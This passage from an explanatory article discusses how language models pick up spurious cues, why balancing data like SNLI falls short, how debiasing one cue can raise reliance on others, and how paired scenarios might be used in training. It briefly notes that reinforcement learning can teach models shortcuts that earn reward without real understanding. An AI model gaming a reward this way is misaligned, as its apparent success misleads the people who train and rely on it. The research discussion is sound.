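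The cues that still mislead large models are harder to remove by balancing the data. A dataset builder can spread the word "nobody" evenly across the three labels in SNLI, but can't balance every link between short distances and walking in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on paired scenarios might help. A developer could also use such pairs in reinforcement learning, where rewarding right answers can otherwise teach shortcuts. If the model were rewarded only for getting both versions right, always recommending driving would earn no reward. None of the studies above tried this, and their results suggest that such training would need testing on kinds of constraint that the pairs left out.

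### What happens to the cues nobody named?

Stacey and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showing that debiasing a model against one cue can increase its reliance on others. As an invented example, suppose word overlap predicts the right label for 90% of the training pairs and a negation rule does so for 85%. Working out who did what gives the right label for every pair but is harder to learn. If researchers balance the data so that overlap predicts nothing, the negation rule becomes the easiest way to get most of the answers right.

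Removing a cue worked better in the experiment with 50 numbers, where small networks learned the harder features once the easy number was gone. But that dataset had only one easy cue, while ordinary text has many, and attempts to remove them may add more. Jin and colleagues warn that reducing a text to short statements could introduce new spurious patterns.

A new cue is also easy to miss, because researchers usually test only for the one they set out to remove. Testing only invalid passives, for instance, would not have shown that BERT was rejecting valid ones too.
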